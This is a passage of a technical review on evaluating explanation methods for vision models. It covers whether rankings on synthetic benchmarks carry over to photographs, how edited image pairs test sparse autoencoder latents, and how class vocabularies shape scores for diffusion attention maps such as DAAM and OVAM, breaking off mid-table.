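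A good score on a synthetic benchmark is evidence only about the kinds of computation the benchmark tests. Input × gradient had an error of 0.000 on two hand-built networks, one that computes a weighted sum and one where the value of one input changes the weight of another. On a network that computes a logical OR, its error was 3.287, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had no error. Its error was 11.899 on a network in which an input of zero is meaningful, as a heart rate of zero would be, because multiplying by the input always assigns zero attribution to an input of zero. On a benchmark that contained only weighted sums, input × gradient would have ranked as highly as any other method.

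The same applies to the image datasets. CLEVR-XAI can show that a method finds the object a question asks about among ten solids on a grey surface, while FunnyBirds can show that it credits the right part of a bird when the parts contribute separately. Neither result covers a network that cancels out the lighting or relies on two objects in combination. To test a method on those cases, researchers have to build images that require that kind of reasoning, then change the images to check that the network uses it.

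## Whether results on synthetic images carry over to photographs

Most users want to explain models that work on photographs, but not every synthetic benchmark is designed for that purpose. Lee and colleagues intended XAI-Units as a controlled environment and state that replicating real-world scenarios was not their goal. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) criticize synthetic datasets in general for offering limited guarantees for realistic settings.

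### Scores, rankings and failures

A result on synthetic images can carry over to photographs in three ways: the scores stay the same, the ranking of the methods stays the same, or the methods fail in the same cases.

Suppose three methods score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on rendered scenes, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on photographs. The ranking has carried over but the scores haven't, so the results on rendered scenes are enough to pick the best method, but not to decide how far to trust its maps.

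A method can score the same on synthetic images and photographs but fail for different reasons. It might miss 20 of 100 objects in rendered scenes because they are small, and 20 of 100 in photographs because they are in shadow. It would score 0.8 on both, but someone who learned from the rendered scenes when to distrust it would watch for small objects in photographs rather than shadowed ones.

To compare scores, a tester needs the same measure and the same kind of ground truth for both sets of images. To compare rankings, they need several methods, all applied to similar networks. They can then compute Spearman's rank correlation,

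$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. To compare failures, the tester needs matched cases, such as a photograph of a street and a synthetic version of the same street.

Testers usually have to change the network along with the images, which further complicates the comparison. A network trained to tell rendered birds apart, for example, can't name the animals in photographs.

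### The same methods on rendered birds and on ImageNet

Studies that report the rank correlation between results on synthetic images and on photographs are hard to find, but it can be computed from the scores in *DECAF* (You, 2026). The paper introduces an attribution method, also called DECAF, that starts with a blurred image and a blurred copy with one part missing, and reveals both step by step. At each step it compares the network's scores for the two images, and it credits the part only with differences that have the same sign as the final one. The paper compares DECAF with existing methods on FunnyBirds and ImageNet, using the same three architectures for both.

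Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) introduced the ImageNet score in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They had created FunnyBirds a year earlier and wanted a test for photographs with the same advantages. They divide a photograph into 16 patches, blank out one at a time, and record how far the network's score for the correct class drops. They then compute the rank correlation between these drops and the patches' attributions. If the drops for four patches were 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the attributions were 10, 2, 4 and 1, the two middle patches would be in the wrong order and the correlation would be 0.8.

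Hesse and colleagues first train the network further on photographs, half of which have a random patch missing, so that it doesn't react to the blank square itself. Before this training, deleting the most damaging patch lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 34 percentage points. Afterwards the drop was 23 points, so about a third of the original loss probably came from the unfamiliar square rather than the missing content.

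The table shows the average rank correlation between attribution and measured importance.

| Method | FunnyBirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DECAF, nine steps | 0.406 | 0.379 |
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.299 | 0.447 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.271 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients, other baseline | 0.200 | 0.295 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |

RISE, the two versions of integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT rank in opposite order on the two datasets, so their rank correlation is −1. Adding DECAF, which beats all four on both datasets, raises the correlation to 0, and adding KernelSHAP as well raises it to 0.09. Someone who used the birds to choose among the first four methods would have picked the one that does worst of the four on photographs.

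But this is one comparison of a few methods. If the order on ImageNet were random, four methods would be reversed one time in 24, and two of the four are practically tied on FunnyBirds. The test also changed with the images. On FunnyBirds, You replaced parts of a bird, such as its beak, but on ImageNet it blanked out squares. KernelSHAP probably rose from third to first because it blanks out the same squares to compute its attributions, which is why You lists it separately. DECAF's lead over a simple before-and-after comparison also shrank from 0.083 on the birds to 0.007 on the photographs, where that comparison used the same deletion as the test. So the type of edit affects the ranking, and the table can't show how much the type of image also matters.

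*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) has a similar problem. It tests methods on FunnyBirds by removing parts, and on photographs of pets with localization measures such as IoU. Any difference in how the methods rank on the two datasets could therefore come from the measures rather than the images.

In other experiments, You tested whether DECAF detects a network's reliance on the background in both synthetic images and photographs, and found that it does. For the synthetic images, You rendered scenes of a single shape in a room and trained networks to recognise the shape while the color of the wall also predicted the label. DECAF's evidence for the wall, minus its evidence for the shape, had a correlation of 0.936 with how badly the networks did when You reversed the link between wall and label. The photographs came from ImageNet-9, a dataset with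 exchangeable backgrounds. There, DECAF's evidence for the background identified the pictures in which a new background disrupted the prediction, with an AUROC of 0.930. Comparing the network's scores before and after the exchange did better, with an AUROC of 0.960. You expected this, since the same exchange determines which predictions count as disrupted.

### Rankings also differ between sets of photographs

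A ranking of attribution methods on synthetic images may differ from one on ImageNet simply because such rankings are unstable. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, measured this instability without synthetic images. They ranked eight attribution methods by how fast a network's accuracy fell as they removed pixels in order of attribution, starting with either the highest or the lowest.

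One study compared how explanation methods rank on satellite images, photographs of food and ImageNet. It compared the datasets in pairs, for three networks and both orders of removal, which gave 18 rank correlations. Only five were above 0.8, the study's threshold for a strong correlation. For example, guided backpropagation did very well on ImageNet with VGG19 but was third worst on food with the same network. Changing the network instead of the dataset gave a strong correlation in only 2 of 18 cases, and changing the order of removal did so in none of 9 cases.

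A low correlation between results on FunnyBirds and ImageNet would therefore not be enough to show that the rendering is the cause. Testing that would require adding a synthetic dataset to a comparison like this one and checking whether its results agree with those on photographs less than results on different sets of photographs agree with each other.

Changing the measure can also reverse a ranking on the same photographs. Vandersmissen and Oramas tested eight explanation methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50. When they deleted the pixels with the highest attribution and recorded how quickly the network's score fell, integrated gradients came first. Under Average Drop, which keeps the highlighted pixels instead, integrated gradients came second to last and RISE came first.

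Synthetic images could still be a special case if a network processes them differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found such a difference for feature visualizations, images that an algorithm generates to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. In the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers, a class's visualization and photographs of that class produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of two different classes.

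Feature visualizations look much stranger than most test images, so this result is a reason for caution about rendered birds, but not evidence against them. *FunnyBirds* (2023) randomizes backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints to bring its birds closer to real conditions. Another way to narrow the gap is to edit only one detail of a photograph.

### Matching latents to annotated attributes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used edited photographs to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained the SAEs on the vectors that CLIP and DINOv2 produce for whole photographs. The photographs came from CUB, a collection of bird images with 312 annotated attributes such as "striped belly", and from MS COCO, whose 80 object labels served as concepts.

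The first step is to find out which latents stand for which attribute. Klotz and colleagues treat a latent as either on or off for each photograph and compare this pattern with the annotations. Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of photographs with the latent on that have the attribute) and recall (the share of photographs with the attribute that have the latent on):

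$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A single latent may cover only part of an attribute. Suppose ten birds have a striped belly, and latent A is on for six of them and for no other bird. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.75. Suppose latent B is on for the other four and for one bird without a striped belly. If a bird counts as striped when either latent is on, the F1 score rises to 0.95.

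Klotz and colleagues therefore let up to three latents stand for an attribute. They pick the latent that fits best, set aside the photographs it covers, and then pick the latent that best fits the rest. They stop when adding another latent no longer improves the F1 score. They recommend favoring precision when choosing each latent, because other latents can make up for low recall. For every type of SAE, these groups matched the annotations better than single latents did.

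A larger SAE has more latents, so some will match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Even the best SAEs scored well below classifiers trained to predict each attribute directly from the same CLIP vectors, so the vectors contain attribute information that the latents don't isolate.

### Edited pairs and the TAPAScore

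A latent that matches an attribute well may not represent that attribute. In one of the paper's examples, the latent that best matches "sports ball" responds most strongly to four tennis scenes, one of which has no visible ball. A latent for tennis would match the label "sports ball" fairly well, because tennis and sports balls often appear together.

To separate them, Klotz and colleagues created counterfactual pairs with Flux2, an image generator that can edit photographs. For synCUB, they gave it a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, and asked it to change only that attribute. For synCOCO, they asked it to remove every instance of one kind of object, such as the umbrellas in a street scene. They removed objects rather than adding them because adding them would often have produced implausible images. After checking, they had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534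 scene pairs.

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched latents switch as they should. Let $z_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is on for the original photograph and 0 if it is off, and let $\hat z_i$ be the same for the edited version. $I_{\text{add}}$ is the group of latents matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and $I_{\text{rem}}$ the group matched to the one it removes. For one pair,

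$$\delta_{\text{add}}=\max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}}\hat z_i-\max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}}z_i,\qquad \delta_{\text{rem}}=\max_{i\in I_{\text{rem}}}\hat z_i-\max_{i\in I_{\text{rem}}}z_i$$

The maximum means that a group counts as on if at least one of its latents is on. Averaging both quantities over all pairs gives

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose an edit changes a bird's belly from solid to striped. Latents 7 and 31 match "striped belly", and latent 52 matches "solid belly". In the original image, only latent 52 is on. In the edited image, latent 31 is on and latent 52 is off. Then $\delta_{\text{add}}=1-0=1$ and $\delta_{\text{rem}}=0-1=-1$, so the pair contributes 2, the maximum. If latent 52 had stayed on, the pair would have contributed 1.

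Klotz and colleagues set $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ to 0 for synCOCO, where nothing is added, so the maximum score there is 1. A TAPAScore of 0.5 for birds therefore doesn't mean the same as 0.5 for scenes. The score also doesn't reflect any change that leaves a latent on, so a latent that falls from 5 to 0.1 when the umbrella disappears counts as not having responded.

A measure of interpretability should at least distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one. Klotz and colleagues tested this with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both, and the matching scores fell clearly. Three existing measures did worse. One, based on whether the images that activate a latent resemble each other, hardly changed. Another, based on predicting attributes from latents, hardly changed for the bird data. The third, based on whether images with similar vectors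 still have similar latents, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

### Larger dictionaries on birds and on scenes

The dictionary size is the number of latents in an SAE. Klotz and colleagues varied it from 128 to 4,096 for four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. The table summarises the results for CLIP. "Matching" is the corrected match with the annotations, and "edits" is the TAPAScore.

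| Type of SAE | Birds, matching | Birds, edits | Scenes, matching | Scenes, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Best at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then levels off | Falls at large sizes |
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Similar to matching | Rises, then levels off | Falls at large sizes |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Similar to matching | Rises, then levels off | Best at 2,048, but lower than for the other types |
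| JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Roughly stable | Rises, then levels off | Falls only at 4,096 |

For the birds, SAEs that matched the annotations better also tended to respond better to edits, with TopK as the main exception. For the scenes, the two scores were almost unrelated across the SAEs when a group of latents represented each label, and negatively related when a single latent did. So for street scenes, how well an SAE's latents match labels on unedited photographs is a poor guide to whether they respond when an object disappears.

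The tennis example suggests a reason. A photograph of a bird has few other objects that could stand in for the attribute, while the court, racket and players remain in a tennis scene after the ball is removed. A large dictionary also has more latents for such combinations of objects. Klotz and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the datasets differ in other ways. The bird edits change attributes in both directions, whereas the scene edits only remove whole objects, and CUB has almost four times as many concepts as COCO.

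The drop at large sizes was also smaller with DINOv2 than with CLIP, and the largest dictionaries responded best for DINOv2's Matryoshka SAEs on birds. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but the best size evidently depends on the model, the type of SAE and the images.

In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues pasted distinct objects into collages and checked whether each kind of object had a latent that turned on when it was present. The contents of a collage are certain, but Klotz and colleagues argue that such images lack visual richness, which may make them unsuitable for testing larger SAEs. SUB (2025), by Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, tests concept bottleneck models on generated images of birds with an attribute that is unusual for their species. These images look more realistic, but they don't show the same bird with and without the attribute,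 so a latent might respond to some other difference between two birds. synCUB takes its 33 species and list of 45 attributes from SUB. It keeps the bird the same when the attribute changes, but the tester has to trust the image editor.

### Whether a generated edit changes only one thing

The editor often failed. Klotz and colleagues used a classifier to flag suspicious pairs, then looked through the 2,504 scene pairs that had passed. They rejected 36% of these, mostly because part of the object was still there. This left no pairs for "mouse". They checked every scene pair in the final dataset by eye.

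For the birds, they reviewed only the flagged pairs. In a later blind check, they rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged bird pairs, and so estimated that roughly 10% of synCUB is faulty. The true share may be a little higher, since they rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs in the blind check, compared with about 8% in the original review.

A pair of images that looks right to a person may still differ in more than one respect for the model. Klotz and colleagues found that the groups of latents for untouched attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the scenes. They consider this low and conclude that indiscriminate switching doesn't explain the high TAPAScores. Some switching is expected, because attributes such as "yellow head" and "yellow throat" can share a latent. The rest could come from unintended changes to the bird or from Flux2 subtly altering the whole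 picture. Counting how many latents switch when Flux2 is asked to reproduce a photograph unchanged would help to tell these causes apart.

In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compared real and generated objects in the same places. They started with 179 photographs, each with one object lying on the road, and used a diffusion model to paint a new object over it, such as a hybrid of several random nouns. They then ran five object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects they find. Four of the detectors take a text prompt, such as "object".

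The best detector, Grounding DINO, found generated objects about as often as real ones, missing 16% of the generated objects and 14% of the real ones. When a box only had to reach an IoU of 0.5 with the true one, it scored 0.66 on generated objects and 0.65 on real ones. But its average precision, which rewards boxes that fit tightly, was only 0.20 on generated objects, compared with 0.55 on real ones. Mütze and colleagues suspect that the generated objects weren't photorealistic enough. The boxes may also have fitted badly because a generated object doesn't always fill the area it was meant to fill, a problem Mütze and colleagues report for another set of their images. In that case, the edit would have made the ground truth less accurate as well as changing the object.

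With the prompt "object on the street", however, YOLO-World missed 26% of the real objects and 49% of the generated ones, and fell from first to third place among the four detectors that take a prompt. Whether the ranking carried over depended on the prompt, since with "object" all five detectors kept the same order.

Mütze and colleagues also compared failures by making four sets of generated objects for the same scenes and counting the misses in each scene. The counts for the generated sets correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.96, and with the counts for the real photographs at 0.44 to 0.61. Each scene has only one real object but twenty generated ones in each set, so the count for the real photographs is much noisier, and the lower correlations don't necessarily mean that the failures differ.

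When Mütze and colleagues painted objects at random places on the road, the misses clustered in certain areas, even when every object was a robot. They suggest placing real objects in those areas to test whether the failures carry over. They also cite Loiseau and colleagues (2024), who found that segmentation models' performance on unusual synthetic scenes was highly correlated with their performance on real ones. These results concern the models' own answers, but the same design would work for explanations. A tester could put a real object and a generated one in the same place, request an explanation map for each, and check whether the method fails on both.

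### Two fields that moved from synthetic images to photographs

Research on disentangled representations has gone through a similar transition. Researchers in this field try to train networks whose internal numbers each correspond to one property of the image, much as an SAE's latents should each stand for one concept. A standard test was dSprites (2017), a set of images that each show a white square, ellipse or heart on black, with varying size, rotation and position. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on such datasets and found that the random seed and the settings often mattered more than the method.

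In the same year, Gondal and colleagues published a dataset for comparing simulated images directly with photographs. A robotic arm moved physical objects in front of a camera while the experimenters controlled seven properties, such as color, size and position. They took over a million photographs and rendered two simulated versions of the same setup. Models trained on the simulations transferred poorly to the photographs. Using the simulations to choose a method and its settings for the photographs worked much better. In 2021, Dittadi and colleagues used a more complex robot scene and found that more disentangled representations did better on tasks with unfamiliar images, including real ones.

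Results carried over less well in object discovery, where methods divide an image into objects without labels. Slot Attention (Locatello and colleagues, 2020) separated the solids almost perfectly in CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes like those in CLEVR-XAI. Yang and Yang reported in 2022 that existing object discovery methods failed catastrophically on real photographs, where the objects' colors and shapes are far more varied.

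DINOSAUR (Seitzer and colleagues, 2023) made progress by keeping slots but reconstructing the features of a DINO model instead of the pixels, and it worked on the photographs in PASCAL VOC and COCO. The basic idea therefore carried over from synthetic images, but only after a change that nobody had reason to make when working with those images.

### Whether explanations that help on one dataset help on another

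The same explanations may also help people on one dataset but not on another. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin and colleagues (2022) showed participants a classifier's answers with attribution maps, then asked them to predict its answers for new images. If the maps helped people understand the classifier, participants who saw them should have predicted better than those who did not.

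The maps helped when the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and when it sorted leaves that untrained people found hard to distinguish. They did not help people predict the mistakes of a classifier on ImageNet. All three datasets consist of photographs, so synthetic images can't explain the difference. A map's usefulness probably depends on what there is to discover about the classifier. A map can show that a classifier looks at the snow behind a wolf, but highlighting a fox does little to explain why a classifier confuses two kinds of fox.

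## Closed and open vocabularies

The vocabulary limits a test as much as the images do. A photograph of a street can show hundreds of things, but a tester can score only the ones that somebody has named and outlined. A method that can make a map for any word may therefore have passed a test that covers only twenty nouns.

### Three vocabularies in one test

"Open vocabulary" can describe three different things, and any of them can be open while the others are closed:

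- The model's vocabulary is the set of words it accepts or returns. A PASCAL VOC classifier returns twenty classes, while a text-to-image model accepts any prompt.
- The explanation method's vocabulary is the set of words it can make maps for or use as names.
- The scorer's vocabulary is the set of words for which the tester has masks or labels.

ConceptAttention explains a model that accepts any prompt, and it can make a map for any word that fits into a single token. But Helbling and colleagues scored it on the classes of ImageNet-Segmentation and PASCAL VOC, so the evaluation used a closed vocabulary.

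Suppose a method accepts 10,000 words but outlines the right object only for the twenty PASCAL VOC classes and produces noise for every other word. On PASCAL VOC, it scores the same as a method that works for all 10,000 words, because the benchmark doesn't test the other 9,980.

A closed list also makes the test easier. Suppose a patch on a boat's hull scores 5 for "boat", 6 for "raft" and 3 for "dog". If the tester gives each patch the highest-scoring word on the VOC list, which doesn't include "raft", this patch correctly gets the label "boat". If "raft" were on the list, the patch would get the wrong label. So good results for "boat" on a short list don't guarantee good results on a longer one.

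### How DAAM makes a map

DAAM can make a map for any word in the prompt. Tang and colleagues made these maps from the model's cross-attention weights. They rejected two standard methods: using gradients, because this would have required a backward pass for every pixel at every denoising step, and changing the input, because even small changes produced very different pictures.

Stable Diffusion's denoising network, a U-Net, shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. It has cross-attention layers at several of these sizes, and each layer has several heads, which compute attention in parallel with their own learned weights. Every head in every layer produces a small map for each word at each denoising step. DAAM enlarges all these maps to the size of the image and adds them up:

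$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{i,\ell,t}\tilde F^{(i)}_{t,\ell,k}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde F$ is the enlarged map for word $k$ from layer $i$, head $\ell$ and step $t$. To get a mask, DAAM keeps every pixel whose total is at least $\tau$ times the map's maximum.

For example, with one layer, two heads and two steps, a pixel on the hull might get weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for "boat", which add up to 1.6, while a pixel on the lake gets 0.6 in total. If 1.6 is the maximum and $\tau=0.4$, the threshold is 0.64 and only the hull pixel is in the mask. With $\tau=0.3$, the threshold is 0.48 and the mask includes both pixels.

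The threshold depends on each word's own maximum, so at least one pixel always passes. DAAM therefore can't return an empty mask, even for an object that isn't in the picture.

### Ordinary prompts and prompts with swapped nouns

Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from COCO captions and another 100 from captions in which they randomly swapped the nouns to describe unlikely scenes. For each countable noun in the prompts, they outlined the object by hand if it appeared in the image. The table shows mIoU for the 80 COCO classes alone and for all the countable nouns.

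| Method | Ordinary, 80 classes | Ordinary, all nouns | Swapped, 80 classes | Swapped, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 82.9 | 32.1 | 76.4 | 31.2 |
| QueryInst | 80.8 | 31.3 | 78.3 | 35.0 |
| Mask2Former | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| DAAM, $\tau=0.4$ | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| Mask of the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

Mask R-CNN, QueryInst and Mask2Former learned from masks of the 80 COCO classes and can only return those classes. CLIPSeg also learned from masks, but it accepts any phrase.

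Mask R-CNN scores about 51 points lower when all the nouns count, because it has no labels for nouns outside COCO. It scores zero on those nouns even if it could have outlined the objects. The images and the network are the same in both columns, so the drop can't come from worse vision.

The scores fit this explanation closely. If Mask R-CNN scores 82.9 on COCO nouns and 0 on all others, an average of 32.1 means that COCO nouns make up 38.7% of the total (32.1/82.9). The same calculation also gives 38.7% for QueryInst and Mask2Former. On the swapped prompts, the three ratios range from 41% to 46%, so something else must also have affected those scores.

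The nouns outside COCO may also be harder to outline, and the open methods give an idea of how much. If 38.7% of the weight is on COCO nouns, DAAM's score $x$ on the others follows from

$$0.387\cdot 64.8+0.613\,x=60.7$$

which gives about 58. The figure for CLIPSeg is about 67. Both do somewhat worse outside COCO, though the objects there aren't smaller on average. (A mask of the whole image scores exactly the object's share of the image, which hardly differs between the two columns.) If Mask R-CNN had lost only as much as CLIPSeg did, it would have scored about 76 on all nouns instead of 32.

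Swapping the nouns lowered DAAM's scores by only two to four points. This is some evidence that its maps don't depend on familiar combinations of objects, although 100 images per set is a small sample.

The test favours DAAM and CLIPSeg because the tester supplies the noun and scores only nouns whose objects are in the image, so neither method has to work out what the image contains. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is probably why DAAM did better than STEGO, a method that groups pixels without using words. STEGO still reached 53.6 on all nouns for the ordinary prompts, only seven points less than DAAM.

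Many words don't name something that can be outlined. In "people running", for example, it is unclear whether "running" should cover only the runners' legs or their swinging arms too. For such words, Tang and colleagues replaced the masks with human ratings. They sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech, and three people rated how well each map reflected its word, from "bad" to "excellent". After they removed words that any rater found too abstract, such as "the", six parts of speech had enough ratings left. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives scored around "good", and numerals and adverbs scored closer to "fair".

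Ratings can be used to score maps for words that nobody could outline, but they measure plausibility. They are also more lenient than masks, because the raters saw the map before deciding what "running" should cover.

### Words that are not in the prompt

DAAM can only make maps for words in the prompt. If the prompt is "monkey with hat walking", it can't make one for "mouth", even though the monkey in the picture has a mouth. *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models* (Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction with a method called OVAM. OVAM saves the query vectors $Q_{i,t}$ that the image patches produced in layer $i$ at step $t$. It then runs a second text, the attribution prompt, through the model's text encoder and the same learned projections to get new key vectors $K'_i$. It computes new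 attention weights from $Q_{i,t}$ and $K'_i$ with the usual cross-attention formula and adds them up in the same way as DAAM. If the attribution prompt is identical to the original prompt, the two methods produce identical maps.

However, the word "mouth" had no part in generating the monkey, so its map can't show how the word influenced the image. It shows which patches would attend to "mouth" if the word were supplied after generation. This can help locate the monkey's mouth, but it is weaker evidence about how the model made the picture than a map for "hat".

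Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested OVAM on two sets of generated images. One contained 600 images from prompts such as "A photograph of a dog", and the other was based on 1,100 COCO captions. Annotators outlined the main object in each image. Although OVAM's main advantage is that it accepts any word, the score was the average IoU over only the twenty VOC classes, and parts such as "mouth" didn't count towards it.

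| Method | Simple prompts | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| DAAM | 66.2 | 48.4 |
| OVAM without refinements | 66.2 | 48.4 |
| OVAM with refinements | 70.4 | 58.2 |
| OVAM with refinements and learned tokens | 82.5 | 69.2 |

The first two rows are identical because the attribution prompt for the simple prompts was the same as the original, and because Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also gave DAAM open-vocabulary maps for the COCO captions, which don't always contain the class name. OVAM's lead in the third row comes entirely from two refinements that sharpen the mask. The scores don't measure the benefit of accepting new words. Measuring it would require counting the captions for which the original DAAM had no map.

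The learned tokens in the last row make the vocabulary closed again, because each new class needs its own annotated mask. For each class, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues adjusted the text vector until its map matched the mask of one annotated image, which takes less than a minute. The adjusted vector for "car" also differs from the one the model receives when a user types "car", so its map is a worse explanation of how the model responds to the word, even though it is a better mask.

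### Newer models and longer lists

Most of these attention methods were developed on one model. *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power* (2026) warns that earlier work relied heavily on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and may not carry over to other architectures. Since 2025, several methods have moved to diffusion transformers, such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.

*Seg4Diff* (2025) found that a few layers of Stable Diffusion 3 do most of the matching between words and regions. When the researchers blurred the attention from patches to words in those layers, the pictures no longer matched their prompts, while blurring it in other layers changed little. This is evidence that the model uses this attention, which comparing the attention with masks can't provide.

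For its segmentation test, however, *Seg4Diff* built each prompt from the names of the classes in the image, such as "car mountain sky water". With that prompt, the method can assign only those four labels, so it can't label a mountain as a building.

In *MAVISEG*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on six collections of photographs with lists of 19 to 150 classes. The table shows mIoU for four of these tests. The two COCO columns use the same 5,000 photographs with different class lists.

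| Method | Model | VOC, 20 classes | ADE20K, 150 classes | COCO, 80 classes | COCO, 27 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 52.7 | 22.2 | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| Seg4Diff | Stable Diffusion 3 | 46.7 | 35.0 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 43.4 | 32.4 | 30.8 | 27.0 |
| GradCAM | CLIP | 39.7 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 26.6 |
| OVAM | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 24.8 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 11.7 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 5.9 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 6.8 |

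ConceptAttention scores highest on VOC but falls behind Seg4Diff, TextSpan and GradCAM on ADE20K. ADE20K's longer class list can't be the whole reason, because the same three methods also beat ConceptAttention on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with only 19 classes. On COCO, where only the class list changes, the six methods keep the same order. But OVAM's score falls by almost half while ConceptAttention's hardly changes, so the class list affects some methods more than others.

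The methods may also not always have had to choose from the whole list, because Chakraborty and colleagues mention in their notes on computing time that the number of concepts varied from image to image.

DAAM scored only 5.9 on VOC, even though its mean average precision, which checks whether each word's map ranks the right pixels above the wrong ones, was 75.7. As in the multi-class test by Helbling and colleagues, each pixel goes to the word with the highest score, which penalises DAAM because its scores for different words aren't on the same scale. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a sofa, and DAAM produces these scores:

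| Pixel | "dog" | "sofa" |
|---|---|---|
| On the dog | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| On the sofa | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both maps are highest on the right object, so the average precision is perfect. But "sofa" scores higher than "dog" at both pixels, so the dog is missing from the result. Each word added to the list is another chance for this to happen. A user who asks what a region shows would get the wrong answer, though they would never notice the problem by looking at one map at a time.

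Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the models contain better information than these methods extract. Their method, MaViSeg, averages the scores over several denoising steps, spreads them between patches with similar features, and compares each patch with a typical example of each class. It raised ConceptAttention's mIoU by 4.0 points on average and Seg4Diff's by 4.5.

MaViSeg builds the typical example for each word from the patches that score highest for that word in a pool of 300 unlabelled photographs. If the pool contains no horse, the example for "horse" comes from patches of other things. When Chakraborty and colleagues used ADE20K photographs to build the examples for VOC words, the examples kept only about 59% of their benefit. The method still accepts any word, but it works best for words whose objects are in the pool.

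An open vocabulary also allows phrases, which can cause failures that a test using only class names would miss. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) made DAAM-style maps for the word "carrot" in pictures that contained both a carrot and an eggplant. The map marked the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot", but the eggplant when the prompt was "a purple carrot". The picture and the query word were the same, so the adjective must have caused the change.

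### Naming units from a fixed list

The names of a model's internal units also depend on a vocabulary. Network Dissection names units using labels from the Broden dataset. If Broden has no label for whiskers, the best available name for a unit that responds to whiskers might be "cat".

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, combined labels from a fixed list to explain units. Their method searches for the logical formula, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", whose regions best match those where the unit is active. With 100 concepts and the connectives AND, OR and AND NOT, there are $100\cdot 300\cdot 300$, or nine million, ways to write a formula with three concepts, though many are equivalent. The formulas can describe a unit that responds to two unrelated things, which a single label can't.

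But no combination of "cat", "white" and "dog" means "whiskers". A larger set of formulas also makes a good match by chance more likely, since adding candidates can raise the best IoU but never lower it. Mu and Andreas offer evidence that doesn't depend on overlap: they used the formulas to make "copy-paste" images, which changed the model's predictions in predictable ways.

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) needs no masks, so a user can replace the list with a longer or more specialised one. CLIP scores every image in a collection against every word on the list, and each unit gets the word whose scores best match its activations. MILAN writes free descriptions and needs no list. However, both methods can only find concepts that appear in the collection of images, as is also the case when naming SAE latents.

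This collection is called the probe dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023) that different probe datasets could lead to very different explanations of the same model. They also found that longer concept lists help only up to a point. In their user studies, explanations became much less useful when they drew on more than 32 concepts.

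### Names from a list that the user writes

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, combined logical formulas with a concept list that the user can replace. The user can list any concepts, and CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that accepts free text, marks them in the probe images. The search for the best formula is the same as before, except that it uses CAT-Seg's masks instead of human-made ones.

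They tried this on a network trained to recognise bird species in CUB, and compared it with two closed-vocabulary alternatives. One used human masks from ADE20K, a dataset of ordinary scenes. The other used the CUB photographs with masks from a segmentation model limited to the COCO classes. The table shows the average IoU for the strongest activations. It also shows how 100 participants rated the explanations, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), on how many of the concepts in each matched the highlighted regions and how many were relevant to the task.

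| Source of the names | Examples | IoU | Match | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human masks, ADE20K scenes | "pool table", "car" | 0.052 | 3.17 | 1.51 |
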